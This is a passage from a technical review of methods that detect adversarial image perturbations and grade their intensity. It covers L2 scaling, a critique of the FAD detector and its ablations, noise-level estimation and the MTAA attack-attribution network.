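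Tanay and Griffin's experiments show the same scaling. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and measured the L2 norm a perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. The norm was 4.6 for 28×28-pixel images and 31 for the same digits enlarged to 200×200. Dividing by √d gives nearly equal values, 0.164 and 0.155, and the perturbations looked about equally strong at both sizes.

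Perturbations with the same RMS change can still do different amounts of harm. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, a budget of 1/255 left an ordinary ResNet18 with 39% accuracy on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, but left an ordinary ResNet50 with almost none on 224×224 images of birds. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since CIFAR-10 has ten categories and the bird task has 200.

A scale based on the L2 norm is also useful because it covers disturbances other than attacks. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) defines strength by the expected squared L2 norm, so that Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and adversarial perturbations are comparable at the same setting.

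Published norms need checking before anyone uses them to assign intensity classes. Yang and colleagues tested FAD on L∞ attacks and listed the average L2 norm of each group. Their FGSM norms are 34.66 at 1/255 and 59.77 at 8/255, but the largest possible norms on 224×224 images are 1.5 and 12.2. FGSM changes almost every value by the full budget, so its L2 norm should rise about eightfold between these two settings, yet the listed values rise only 1.7-fold. A different pixel scale cannot explain this, because it would change both norms by the same factor.

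### Limits that cover the whole range

Yang and colleagues trained FAD on attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 2 and 8. Such a classifier will still assign a class to a perturbation of size 4, but its training does not determine which class is correct. If the class boundaries are halfway between the training sizes, they are 1.5 and 5, and size 4 belongs with size 2. If they are the geometric means, which treat every doubling as an equal step, they are √(1 × 2) ≈ 1.4 and √(2 × 8) = 4, and size 4 is exactly on the boundary between the two larger classes.

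The scheme below avoids the problem by using intervals. Each limit is twice the one before, and the last class has no upper limit. The limits lie between the most common L∞ budgets, so a standard FGSM test does not put all its images on the edge of a class. The examples assume that the attack uses its whole budget.

| Class | RMS change, grey levels | L2 norm, 224×224 colour | L2 norm, 32×32 colour | Examples |
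|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | clean images |
| 1 | up to 0.75 | up to 1.14 | up to 0.16 | L2 = 1 at 224×224 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.14 to 2.28 | 0.16 to 0.33 | L2 = 2 at 224×224; FGSM at 1/255 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 2.28 to 4.56 | 0.33 to 0.65 | L2 = 4 at 224×224; L2 = 0.5 at 32×32; FGSM at 2/255 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 4.56 to 9.13 | 0.65 to 1.30 | L2 = 8 at 224×224; FGSM at 4/255 |
| 5 | over 6 | over 9.13 | over 1.30 | FGSM at 8/255 |

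Class 1 is the hardest to define because it has no natural lower limit. The smallest change an 8-bit file can hold is one value moved by one step, and no detector could reliably tell the result from a clean image. Counting everything below a minimum size as clean would mislabel successful attacks if the minimum were high enough to make the classifier's task easy. For example, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations against Inception v3 fooled the model with a mean L2 norm of 0.32 on 299×299 images, an RMS change of only 0.16 grey levels.

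### The number of classes and their order

More classes are useful only if the system treats them differently. In the JPEG measurements for the vision transformer, the best quality setting was the same at budgets of 4 and 8, so the clean images and the four budgets need only four classes. For the four fixed defences under FGSM, one class for all the perturbed images would be enough. It makes sense to measure the defences at closely spaced perturbation sizes first, then merge neighbouring classes that share a best defence. Merging is easy if the dataset stores the measured size of each perturbation as well as its class.

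Intensity classes also have an order, but the usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, does not take it into account. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Yang and colleagues trained FAD with this loss.

Ordinal regression uses the order. One common form replaces the single choice among K classes with K − 1 yes-or-no questions: is the class above 0, is it above 1, and so on. If q_k is the predicted probability that the class is above k, and t_k is 1 when that is true and 0 when it is false, the loss is

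−Σ_k [ t_k log q_k + (1 − t_k) log(1 − q_k) ]

Suppose there are four classes, numbered 0 to 3, and the correct one is class 1. Model A gives them the probabilities 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05. Model B gives them 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.30, so it puts more weight on the most distant class. Cross-entropy is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51 for both. The ordinal loss uses the probabilities that the class is above 0, 1 and 2, which are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.05 for model A, and 0.95, 0.35 and 0.30 for model B. This loss is 0.53 for model A and 0.84 for model B, so training would penalize model B's mistake more.

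The ordinal loss should help most where a classifier makes large errors, such as mistaking a heavy perturbation for a faint one. FAD had little room for such improvement on attacks against its own victim model, because its few errors there were all off by one level. The loss also treats the step from class 0 to class 1 like any other, although this step separates clean images from attacked ones and may matter more to the choice of defence. Giving that step a larger weight can correct for this.

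### Building the labelled set

To build the labelled set, the researcher should split the clean images into training and test groups before attacking them. Otherwise, a perturbed copy of a training image can end up in the test group. After the split, the researcher runs the attack on every image at every level, with budgets that vary across each level's interval so that the set includes more than a few fixed perturbation sizes.

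The next step is to save the results in the format the detector will receive before measuring them. Rounding to whole grey levels matters for faint perturbations. If the changes in a 224×224 colour image follow a normal distribution with an L2 norm of 1, about 55% of them are smaller than half a grey level and disappear. The rest are rounded to whole levels, and the norm rises to about 1.09. At an original norm of 0.3, nearly 99% of the changes disappear and the norm falls to about 0.16. The human study on pose estimation left out changes smaller than one grey level because a screen cannot show them.

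AutoAttack's output can include clean images. Its code starts from a copy of the clean images and replaces an image only when an attack has made the model misclassify it. Images on which every attack fails therefore come back unaltered, as do images the model misclassified from the start, because the code never attacks them. If a researcher labels the whole output with the perturbation budget, these clean images get a false label.

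The faintest class would contain the largest share of untouched images. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary ResNet18 classified 91.67% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 39.15% after AutoAttack at 1/255. The standard code would leave unchanged both the 39.15% that survived the attack and the 8.33% that were misclassified from the start, so 47.5% of the images labelled "1/255" would be untouched. The share would be 14.8% at 2/255 and 8.3% at 8/255. Measuring each image's perturbation identifies all the untouched images, since theirs is exactly zero, but the code reports only the largest perturbation in the whole set.

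AutoAttack also runs its attacks in a fixed order, and each one receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. Against an undefended model, the first attack, a version of PGD, may succeed on nearly every image. FAB and Square Attack then contribute few images or none, and the training set is less varied than one would expect from an ensemble. Recording which attack produced each image would show whether this happened.

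PGD on its own, by contrast, returns a perturbed image even when the model still classifies it correctly. The perturbation has a nonzero size, so the image could stay in a set labelled by size, but most researchers would remove it because it isn't an adversarial example.

Removing the images on which an attack failed also creates a bias, because weak attacks fail on more images than strong ones. The classes then contain different pictures, and a classifier could learn to recognise the pictures instead of the perturbations. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which studies how attacks distribute their changes, deals with the same problem by comparing only the images on which the attack succeeded under every condition.

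Yang and colleagues built FAD's dataset in a similar way. Of 10,000 clean images, they kept the 3,224 on which AutoAttack succeeded at all three levels. One clean and three attacked versions of each gave 12,896 training images in four equal classes. For the test set, they kept 410 of 3,000 images. Equal classes stop the classifier from favouring the most common label, but real traffic is mostly clean, so the classifier's probabilities need adjusting. For example, the classifier might give an image a 90% chance of being in class 1 and a 10% chance of being clean. If 99% of the traffic is clean and the rest is divided equally among the three attacked classes, the adjusted chance that the image is clean is about 97%.

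The stricter selection also leaves only images on which the weakest attack succeeds. Neither FAD's training data nor its main test included heavy perturbations of images on which a light attack had failed. A second test set, made from the discarded images at the levels where the attack did succeed, would show whether the classifier also works on those images.

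## Training a network to recognise the intensity class

Once every image has an intensity label, a network can be trained by ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts its weights until it predicts the labels. Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 with fine-grained adversarial detection (FAD). FAD amplifies the fine detail in an image and passes the result to a network with four outputs: clean, or attacked with an L2 budget of 1, 2 or 8. After training, FAD works without the victim model.

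### How FAD processes an image

Yang and colleagues got the idea of amplifying detail from comparing frequency spectra. They averaged the spectra of 3,000 clean images and of 3,000 AutoAttack images at each of the three budgets. From one level to the next, the spectra differed most at the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They concluded that amplifying those frequencies should make the levels easier to tell apart.

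FAD separates the frequencies with a Haar wavelet transform, which treats the image as a grid of separate 2×2 pixel blocks. Take a block with the values a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. The transform replaces them with four other numbers:

- A = (a + b + c + d) / 2, which is twice the block's average
- H = (a + b − c − d) / 2, the difference between the rows
- V = (a − b + c − d) / 2, the difference between the columns
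- D = (a − b − c + d) / 2, the difference between the diagonals

Collected over all blocks, the A values form a coarse copy of the image at half the resolution, and H, V and D form three detail bands. FAD multiplies the detail bands by α = 2, leaves A alone and reverses the transform. For the top-left pixel, the reverse transform is a = (A + H + V + D) / 2, so the new value is

a′ = (A + αH + αV + αD) / 2

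If m is the mean of the block, then A / 2 = m and (H + V + D) / 2 = a − m. Therefore

a′ = m + α(a − m)

The same formula holds for the other three pixels, so the whole wavelet procedure doubles each pixel's difference from the mean of its block.

For example, a block with the values 100, 104, 98 and 110 has a mean of 103. The transform gives A = 206, H = −2, V = −8 and D = 4. Doubling H, V and D and reversing the transform gives 97, 105, 93 and 117. The mean is still 103, and each pixel is twice as far from it as before.

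Anyone who knows α can undo this step, because a = m + (a′ − m) / α for any α above 0. The processed image therefore contains the same information as the original, provided that nothing clips values outside the usual range. (A block with one white and three black pixels would contain values of about 446 and −64.) Yang and colleagues describe no clipping.

The step also doubles the picture's own fine detail, so the perturbation stands out more against the coarse content but not against texture. If the pixel changes are independent of each other, the detail bands contain on average three quarters of the squared L2 norm of δ. Doubling those bands multiplies the squared norm by 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 3.25, and the norm by about 1.8. This factor is the same for all three budgets, so their ratios stay at 1 : 2 : 8.

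The processed image goes into a small residual network. Each residual block computes Y = F(X) + X, where X is the block's input and F is the function it learns. The block therefore only has to learn a change to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. FAD's network has 16 layers: one convolution layer, seven residual blocks of two convolution layers each, and a final layer with four outputs.

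The network's first layer could do the amplification itself if its filters were slightly larger. It uses 3×3 filters that move two pixels at a time, so each filter position overlaps two Haar blocks in each direction, and its output is a weighted sum of at most 4×4 original pixels. A first layer with 4×4 filters could compute the same numbers from the unprocessed image, so any benefit of the wavelet step must come from easier training.

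### The data and the AutoAttack results

Yang and colleagues chose ten ImageNet categories at random, took 1,000 pictures from each and resized them to 224×224 pixels. They trained a ResNet-34 classifier on 600 pictures per category and used it as the victim model. For the detector, they kept the pictures on which AutoAttack succeeded at all three budgets, which gave 3,224 for training and 410 for testing.

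It is unclear from the paper where the test pictures came from and whether they were entirely separate from the training pictures. Yang and colleagues drew 300 candidates per category from what they call the verification set, but the validation part of their own 10,000 pictures had only 200 per category, and ImageNet's official validation set has 50.

Yang and colleagues trained the detector for 100 passes through the data. They trained each model five times and kept the best run, but did not say which images they used to choose it. The table shows how the chosen FAD model classified the four versions of each of the 410 test pictures. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

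| Test images | Classified as clean | As 1 | As 2 | As 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 410 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 1 | 1 | 409 | 0 | 0 | 99.76% |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 2 | 0 | 5 | 405 | 0 | 98.78% |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 410 | 100% |

FAD misclassified six of 1,640 images, for an average accuracy of 99.63%, and each time it underestimated the intensity by one level. A network can evidently learn to recognise perturbation sizes from the altered image alone, at least when the attack, the victim model and the exact perturbation budgets are the same in testing as in training.

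The network made no errors on 410 clean images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.73% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In a stream of 10,000 images of which 100 are adversarial, that rate would produce about 72 false alarms. A test on several thousand clean images would narrow the range considerably, and would not require running any attacks.

A network might also separate attacked images from clean ones by their fractional pixel values. Yang and colleagues do not mention rounding the attacked images to whole grey levels, as saving them in an ordinary image file would, and unrounded images can contain fractional values that clean ones lack. A network in a system that receives files could not use this difference, because the values would already be rounded.

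Yang and colleagues compared FAD with two binary detectors, which they trained on the same clean and AutoAttack images. SpectralDefense computes the strength of each frequency in the image and passes these values to logistic regression, a linear classifier. SID, the sensitivity inconsistency detector, trains a second version of the victim on wavelet-transformed images and looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. For this comparison, any nonzero class from FAD counts as "adversarial". The figures are percentages of correct answers.

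| Test images | FAD | SID | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 92.20 | 63.66 |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 1 | 99.76 | 66.83 | 40.49 |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 2 | 100 | 86.83 | 50.00 |
| AutoAttack, L2 = 8 | 100 | 100 | 97.32 |

At the lowest perturbation budget, SpectralDefense did little better than guessing. It flagged 40.49% of the attacked images, but also 36.34% of the clean ones. SID did much better, though it missed a third of the faintest perturbations.

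FAD may outperform SpectralDefense because of its intensity labels or only because its classifier is larger. FAD trains a 16-layer network on the full image, while SpectralDefense fits a linear model to a spectrum. Training the same 16-layer network with only two labels, "clean" and "adversarial", would separate the effect of the intensity labels from the effect of the larger classifier. Yang and colleagues do not report this test, so the comparison does not show that learning the intensity makes a detector better at finding attacks.

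### Whether high frequencies reveal the intensity

The averaged spectra are weaker evidence for the high-frequency explanation than they seem. At a given frequency, let X be the image's component and D the perturbation's. If D is small compared with X and its phase is unrelated, adding it raises the average magnitude by about

|D|² / (4|X|)

The rise is larger where |X| is small, and natural images have much smaller components at high frequencies than at low ones. Suppose |D| is 1 everywhere, while |X| is 100 at a low frequency and 10 at a high one. The rise is then 0.0025 at the low frequency and 0.025 at the high one. A perturbation equally strong at all frequencies would therefore produce the same kind of pattern that Yang and colleagues saw.

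Their ablations, which removed or replaced parts of FAD, test the explanation more directly. The error counts below are again calculated from the percentages, out of 1,640.

| Version | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| FAD as published (Haar, α = 2) | 99.63% | 6 |
| No transform (α = 1) | 99.39% | 10 |
| Another wavelet, Bior1.3 | 99.21% | 13 |
| Fourier transform instead of a wavelet | 96.65% | 55 |
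| All fine detail removed (α = 0) | 95.79% | 69 |
| VGG16 as the detector, with the Haar step | 95.49% | 74 |
| VGG16 as the detector, without it | 49.70% | 825 |

The wavelet step hardly matters for FAD's own network. It improves the result by only four images, after Yang and colleagues tried seven values of α and kept the best of five runs for each setting. Even in the most favourable case, where the two versions disagreed only on those four images, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. With the Bior1.3 wavelet, the network did slightly worse than with no transform, by a similar margin.

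At α = 0, every pixel takes the mean of its block, so the network's input is effectively a 112×112-pixel image. If the pixel changes are independent, averaging four of them also halves the typical size of the perturbation. The network still classified almost 96% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, which shows that much of the signal lies outside the finest detail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the distinguishing features include some low-frequency signals.

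Fine detail contributes something, because removing it raised the errors from 10 to 69, far more than the differences between the network's other settings. The averaged picture still contains middle frequencies, since the Haar step removes only detail smaller than two pixels. The published ablations omit two tests. Averaging over blocks of 4×4 and 8×8 pixels would show where the signal disappears, and giving the network only the detail bands would show whether they are sufficient.

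The Fourier result is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A Fourier transform separates high frequencies from low ones more cleanly than the Haar transform does, so using it to amplify the high frequencies should have worked at least as well. Instead, it produced 55 errors, compared with 10 for no transform. However, Yang and colleagues do not say where they set the boundary between high and low frequencies, and a poor choice could explain the result.

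Amplification clearly helped only VGG16, an older type of network without residual blocks. Without amplification, VGG16's accuracy was 49.70%, close to the 50% that a network would score if it recognised only the heaviest perturbations and gave all other images the same label. With amplification, VGG16 nearly matched the other networks. SqueezeNet and a vision transformer also improved.

The unprocessed image holds the same information, so VGG16 probably failed because of how it was trained. Suppose a filter in the first layer responds to fine detail with weight w. On the amplified image, its response per unit of original detail is u = αw. The gradient with respect to w is also α times larger, so a step of plain gradient descent changes u by α² times as much as it would on the unprocessed image. With α = 2, the first layer learns to use fine detail four times as fast. Yang and colleagues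 trained every detector at the same learning rate, 0.0003, which may have been too low for VGG16. Repeating the test at several learning rates would show whether VGG16 needs the wavelet step.

A study from the same period supports the view that preprocessing mainly eases learning. For *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, the researchers trained a ResNet50 to sort successful attacks on Imagenette into 17 classes. Four attacks at four budgets each made up 16 of them, and the last was a patch attack, which changes one confined area of the image. They repeated the training four times from different starting weights and compared several inputs:

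| Input to the network | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| The attacked image | 54.84% ± 15.62 |
| The attacked image minus its JPEG-compressed version | 85.05% ± 0.83 |
| The true perturbation δ | 99.4% ± 0.15 |

The JPEG difference is a function of the attacked image, so it cannot contain any information that the image lacks. Using it still raised accuracy by 30 points and made the outcome far less dependent on the starting weights. The standard deviation of nearly 16 points for unprocessed images also shows how much variation between runs can be missed by reporting only the best of five.

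FAD reached 99.39% on unprocessed images, compared with 54.84%, but its task was easier. It had four classes instead of 17, did not have to name the attack, and had no budgets below 1. Adding L2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the fingerprint study reduced accuracy with the JPEG difference from 85.05% to 72.11%. The network then misclassified most images from that L2 attack except those with the largest budgets. Closely spaced classes of faint perturbations are evidently much harder to tell apart than FAD's classes.

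In 2021, Goebel and colleagues provided better evidence that high frequencies help. Their network had one class for clean images and 12 for attacked images, each defined by the attack (FGSM or PGD), the network attacked (ResNet50 or VGG16) and the attack's settings. For FGSM, the setting was the step size, 1 or 3 grey levels, which is also the budget because FGSM takes a single step. They compared three inputs: the raw image; the output of a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and returns zero in uniform areas; and co-occurrence matrices, which count how often each pair of values appears in adjacent pixels.

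Their detailed results give the share of FGSM images that the network assigned to FGSM with the correct step size, regardless of which victim model it predicted. This share averaged 87% with raw images, 95% with the Laplacian filter and 99% with co-occurrence matrices. The largest gain was on the faint perturbations made against VGG16. The network misclassified 24.4% of these as clean with raw images, 7.3% with the Laplacian filter and 1.2% with co-occurrence matrices.

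Raw images were still the best input for telling all 13 classes apart, because the two kinds of preprocessing made the victims harder to distinguish. Emphasising the differences between neighbouring pixels can therefore make the size of an FGSM perturbation easier to learn while making other facts about the attack harder to learn.

High-frequency energy is an unreliable measure of intensity because it depends on the shape of a perturbation as well as its size. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a detector that scores images using the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a test on a photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, a smooth perturbation changed the score by only about 1%. FGSM raised the score more than PGD at the same budget, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount and PGD often does not.

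FAD's wavelet step has the same property. If a perturbation changes all four pixels of each block equally, it has no Haar detail, and the step leaves its L2 norm unchanged. If the changes within each block cancel out, the perturbation is all detail, and the step doubles its norm. Two perturbations of equal size can therefore enter the network with norms that differ by a factor of two, the same gap as between FAD's classes 1 and 2.

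FAD seems to recognise patterns typical of attacks on its own ResNet-34 and estimate their strength, rather than just measure high-frequency energy. A version trained on Gaussian noise recognised few of the fainter attacks, and FAD missed nearly all faint perturbations made against a different victim network. A detector that measured only the energy of the added pattern should have done better in both cases.

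### Earlier work on grading perturbations

Several groups had graded perturbations by intensity before 25 January 2023, when Yang and colleagues submitted their paper, which claims that FAD is the first intensity classifier. The FGSM classes that Goebel and colleagues used in March 2021 distinguished two perturbation sizes, although each class also specified the attack and the victim model.

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, came closer. They sorted images into five ordered levels: clean, and L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Their method ignores the pixel pattern and examines how the victim model responds to a further attack:

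1. Starting from the incoming image, run six small steps of an iterative attack against the victim.
2. Compute the gradients of the victim's outputs at the start and after each step, and measure how closely their directions agree. They agree more if someone has already attacked the image in a similar way, and more still if the perturbation is large.
3. Summarise the agreement in two numbers.
4. Estimate the level from these by ordinal regression, with a small classifier for each of the four yes-or-no questions. The number of "yes" answers is the estimated level.

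The classifiers needed only 50 training pictures, each in a clean and an attacked version, but their estimates were rough. Across five PGD-like attacks, the average error was 1.53 levels for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1.50 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and 1.16 for a Swin transformer on ImageNet. If the five levels are equally common, always choosing the middle level gives an average error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 levels, which is lower than two of the three results. Zhou and Patel had tuned the classifiers to raise few false alarms, which pushes the estimates towards zero. They also did not need precise levels, because they counted any level above zero as a successful detection.

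Zhu and colleagues presented their graded defence in Shanghai on 9 December 2022, nearly seven weeks before Yang and colleagues submitted FAD. The graded defence estimates the noise in an image and uses a threshold to label the perturbation small or large. Its scale is coarser than FAD's and has no class for clean images, but it serves the same purpose of choosing a defence that suits the strength of the attack. The 17-class fingerprint study appeared in January 2023, the same month that Yang and colleagues submitted their paper.

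The claim to be first is therefore too broad. A narrower claim is consistent with these four earlier or simultaneous works, none of which trained a single network to classify images, including clean ones, by the L2 size of the perturbation alone.

### Work since 2023

No independent group appears to have published a replication of FAD's results or a direct extension of the method, so the 99.63% figure rests on one team's 410 test pictures. A replication that reported the average and spread over several runs would take little compute, because the original detector trained on a single consumer graphics card.

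Some newer detectors use perturbation size only as a test condition. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) reports results on CIFAR-10 for several "attack intensities", which are PGD budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, but its detector's output is binary. The detector did better than the other methods at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and slightly worse than one of them at 1/255. Several methods did very well from 8/255 upwards.

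*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a binary detector that combines two scores, which could also help classify intensity. In tests on CIFAR-10 at ten L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, one score generally became better at separating attacked images from clean ones as the budget grew, while the other often became worse. The combined score varied more smoothly than either, which is useful because a binary detector should work at every budget. An intensity classifier would instead keep the two scores separate and learn to predict the perturbation's size from them, although the way the scores changed with budget also depended on the attack.

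## Estimating intensity as a continuous number

FAD can output only one of the budgets in its training data. An intensity estimator outputs a continuous number, so a perturbation of size 4 can receive a value between those for 2 and 8. The defender can choose the class limits afterwards and move them whenever the defences change.

Researchers have tried three approaches: measuring the perturbation as if it were camera noise, training a network to recover the attacker's settings, and using a diffusion model to measure how atypical an image is. None of these approaches outputs the norm of δ itself.

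### Measuring the perturbation as camera noise

Denoising software works best when it is given the picture's noise level. Blind noise estimation estimates that level from the noisy picture alone. *Single-Image Noise Level Estimation for Blind Denoising* (Liu, Tanaka and Okutomi, 2013) presents the version that Zhu and colleagues later used to separate small adversarial perturbations from large ones. This version assumes white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere.

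The method cuts each colour channel into overlapping patches. Tanaka, in *Noise Level Estimation from a Single Image*, the published code, sets the default size at 7×7 pixels. Each patch is then a list of 49 values, y = x + e, where x is the clean patch and e is noise with variance σ². Take any set of 49 weights u whose squares sum to 1. Across the patches, the weighted sum uᵀy has the variance

Var(uᵀy) = Var(uᵀx) + σ²

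because the noise is unrelated to the picture and equally strong in every direction u. The covariance matrix of the patches is therefore Σ_y = Σ_x + σ²I, and adding σ²I raises every eigenvalue by σ²:

λ_min(Σ_y) = λ_min(Σ_x) + σ²

The smallest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction in which the patches vary least, which is almost zero in smooth parts of a clean image. For example, if brightness changes steadily across a patch, its average, horizontal slope and vertical slope describe it completely. Such patches vary in three directions and not in the other 46, so λ_min(Σ_x) = 0 and the smallest eigenvalue of the noisy patches is σ².

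Texture can fill all 49 directions, so Liu, Tanaka and Okutomi keep only patches with little of it. They measure texture by the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a flat patch, all of those differences come from noise, and their total approximately follows a gamma distribution. Liu and Song (2025), in *An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product*, give the resulting threshold as

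τ = σ² · F⁻¹(q, N/2, (2/N) · tr(D_hᵀD_h + D_vᵀD_v))

Here N is the number of pixels in a patch, D_h and D_v are the matrices that compute horizontal and vertical differences, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the gamma distribution function. With q = 0.99, the default in Tanaka's code, noise alone would exceed τ in 1% of flat patches. The threshold depends on σ, which is unknown, so the algorithm estimates σ from all the patches, discards those above τ, and estimates σ again from the rest. The code repeats this three times by default.

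The output is one standard deviation per colour channel, in grey levels if the pixel values run from 0 to 255. For white noise, this equals the RMS change r that the intensity scale above uses. FGSM changes nearly every value by ε, so if the signs were random, a budget of 8/255 would give an estimate of about 8.

The 2013 estimator is very accurate on true white noise. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (Nakamura and Kobayashi, 2019) added Gaussian noise of 12.37 grey levels to a nearly noise-free photograph, and the estimator was off by only 0.03.

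The smallest eigenvalue tends to underestimate the noise variance σ², as Chen, Zhu and Heng (2015) explain in *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation*. With s patches, each noise-only eigenvalue estimates σ² with a standard deviation of about σ²√(2/s), so the smallest of many is usually too low. Their method removes the largest eigenvalues one by one until the mean of the rest equals the median, and takes that mean as σ².

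Liu and Song also list a correction from 2020, which divides the smallest eigenvalue by 1 − 1.8606√((w² − 2)/s) for s patches, each w pixels wide. A 224×224 channel has 47,524 patches of 7×7 pixels. By this formula, the uncorrected noise level is about 3% too low if all of them pass the texture test, and 23% too low if only 1,000 do. Without the correction, the same perturbation would therefore get a lower estimate in a heavily textured image than in a plain one.

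Liu and Song estimate noise as a weighted sum of several small eigenvalues, with weights fitted on images with known noise. Their final matrix holds the covariance matrices of the three colour channels in separate blocks, so its eigenvalues are exactly those of the separate channels. Any gain over older methods must therefore come from the fitted weights, although Liu and Song argue that treating the channels as a single object preserves information that separate processing loses.

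### Where the white-noise assumption fails

Adversarial perturbations follow the gradient of a network, so neighbouring pixels may change together. The smallest eigenvalue then reflects the perturbation's strength in its weakest direction, which can be far below its average strength. For two neighbouring pixels with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues σ²(1 + ρ) and σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the size estimated from the smaller eigenvalue is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times the true size.

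The error grows with patch size. If the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.5 and halves with each further pixel across or down, the smallest eigenvalue in a 7×7 patch is about 12% of the variance. The estimate is then about 35% of the true size, so a budget of 8/255 would be estimated at less than 3/255. A threshold on this estimate therefore separates perturbations by smoothness as well as size.

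The choice of patches adds two more errors. The estimator measures mainly flat areas such as the background, which an L2 attack can leave almost untouched while concentrating its changes on the object in the picture. Where the background is pure white, pixel values can only decrease. If half of the FGSM changes there are upward, they have no effect. The resulting changes are either 0 or −ε, with a standard deviation of ε/2, so the estimate for that area is half the budget.

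Camera noise also counts towards the estimated intensity. Nakamura and Kobayashi took pictures at settings ranging from low sensitivity with a one-second exposure to very high sensitivity with a 1/8000-second exposure. The noise in the raw sensor images reached 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 31 grey levels. A clean photograph taken at very high sensitivity can therefore contain more noise than a standard attack adds.

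On ordinary PNG and JPEG photographs, the estimators from 2013 and 2015 failed even as measures of camera noise. Processing inside the camera mixes neighbouring pixels, so the noise is no longer white. Nakamura and Kobayashi proposed comparing colour channels instead, since picture detail is similar in red, green and blue while sensor noise is mostly independent. If α is the mean of the three channels' variances in a patch and β is the variance of their average, the estimate is

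σ̂² = (3/2)(α − β)

This method needs no assumption about neighbouring pixels, but it requires the noise to be independent between channels. If the noise has correlation ρ between channels, the expected result is σ²(1 − ρ). Correlations measured in a JPEG image were about 0.5, which would reduce the estimated noise level to 71% of the true one. The method would not detect a perturbation that changed all three colours equally.

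### Predicting the attacker's setting

A network can learn the structure of adversarial perturbations instead of assuming they have none. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces multi-task adversarial attribution (MTAA), which trains a network to identify the attack algorithm, the victim model and the attack's main setting.

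The first approach was an ordinary classifier with 300 classes, one for each combination of three attacks, five victim models and 20 settings. Each class had 160 training images and 20 test images. For FGSM and PGD, the setting was the budget ε, from 10/255 to 200/255 in steps of 10/255. For Carlini–Wagner, it was the confidence κ, from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. A prediction counted as correct only if the attack, the victim model and the setting were all correct.

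| Attack | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.15% | 98.85% |
| PGD | 63.45% | 80.90% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26.05% | 12.70% |

Guessing would be right 0.33% of the time. A 15-class version without the settings reached 97.90% accuracy on ImageNet, so most of the errors above are in the setting. FGSM's budget is the easiest to recognise because the attack changes almost every pixel value by the full amount. The poor result for Carlini–Wagner is unsurprising, since κ does not fix the size of the perturbation.

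MTAA replaces the 300 classes with two classifiers and a regression, which outputs the setting as a number. The image passes through two sets of layers:

- **The perturbation extractor.** A ResNet101 network turns the image into feature maps f′, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and expands it again) learns to output the part of f′ that the attack added. Its training loss is the mean of (f′ − G(R(f′)) − f)², where f holds the feature maps of the clean original, R is the encoder and G the decoder. Training therefore needs pairs of clean and attacked images.
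- **The adversarial-only extractor.** A shared ResNet101 feeds two branches, one for the victim and one for the attack and its setting. The second branch combines early layers, which respond to small details, with late ones, which cover larger areas.

The regression adds a weighted sum of these features to a weighted sum of the attack classifier's outputs. It needs the classifier's outputs because an intensity of 50 means a budget of 50/255 for FGSM but a confidence of 50 for Carlini–Wagner.

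The three tasks have losses on very different scales, so Guo and colleagues let the training adjust their weights:

L = L₁/(2s₁²) + L₂/s₂² + L₃/s₃² + log s₁ + log s₂ + log s₃

L₁ is the squared error of the setting, L₂ and L₃ are the cross-entropy losses for the attack and the victim, and the network learns s₁, s₂ and s₃ along with its other parameters. For a fixed L₁, the total is smallest when s₁² = L₁, which makes the first term 1/2. The other two terms equal 1/2 by the same calculation, so no task dominates the total just because of its units. In an ablation with a smaller network, switching from a plain sum to this weighting raised the accuracy on victim models from 70.82% to 95.98% and reduced the error of the setting from 8.7 to 7.9.

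The full network had a root-mean-square error of 6.79 on ImageNet, with ε in units of 1/255 and κ unchanged. A ResNet101 trained on the setting alone had an error of 7.33, so learning the three tasks together helped only a little. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, rounding to the nearest label would be right when the error was below 5, half the spacing of the ε labels. The probability is

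P(|error| < 5) = 2Φ(5/6.79) − 1 ≈ 0.54

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. About 97% of the estimates would be within one label of the truth.

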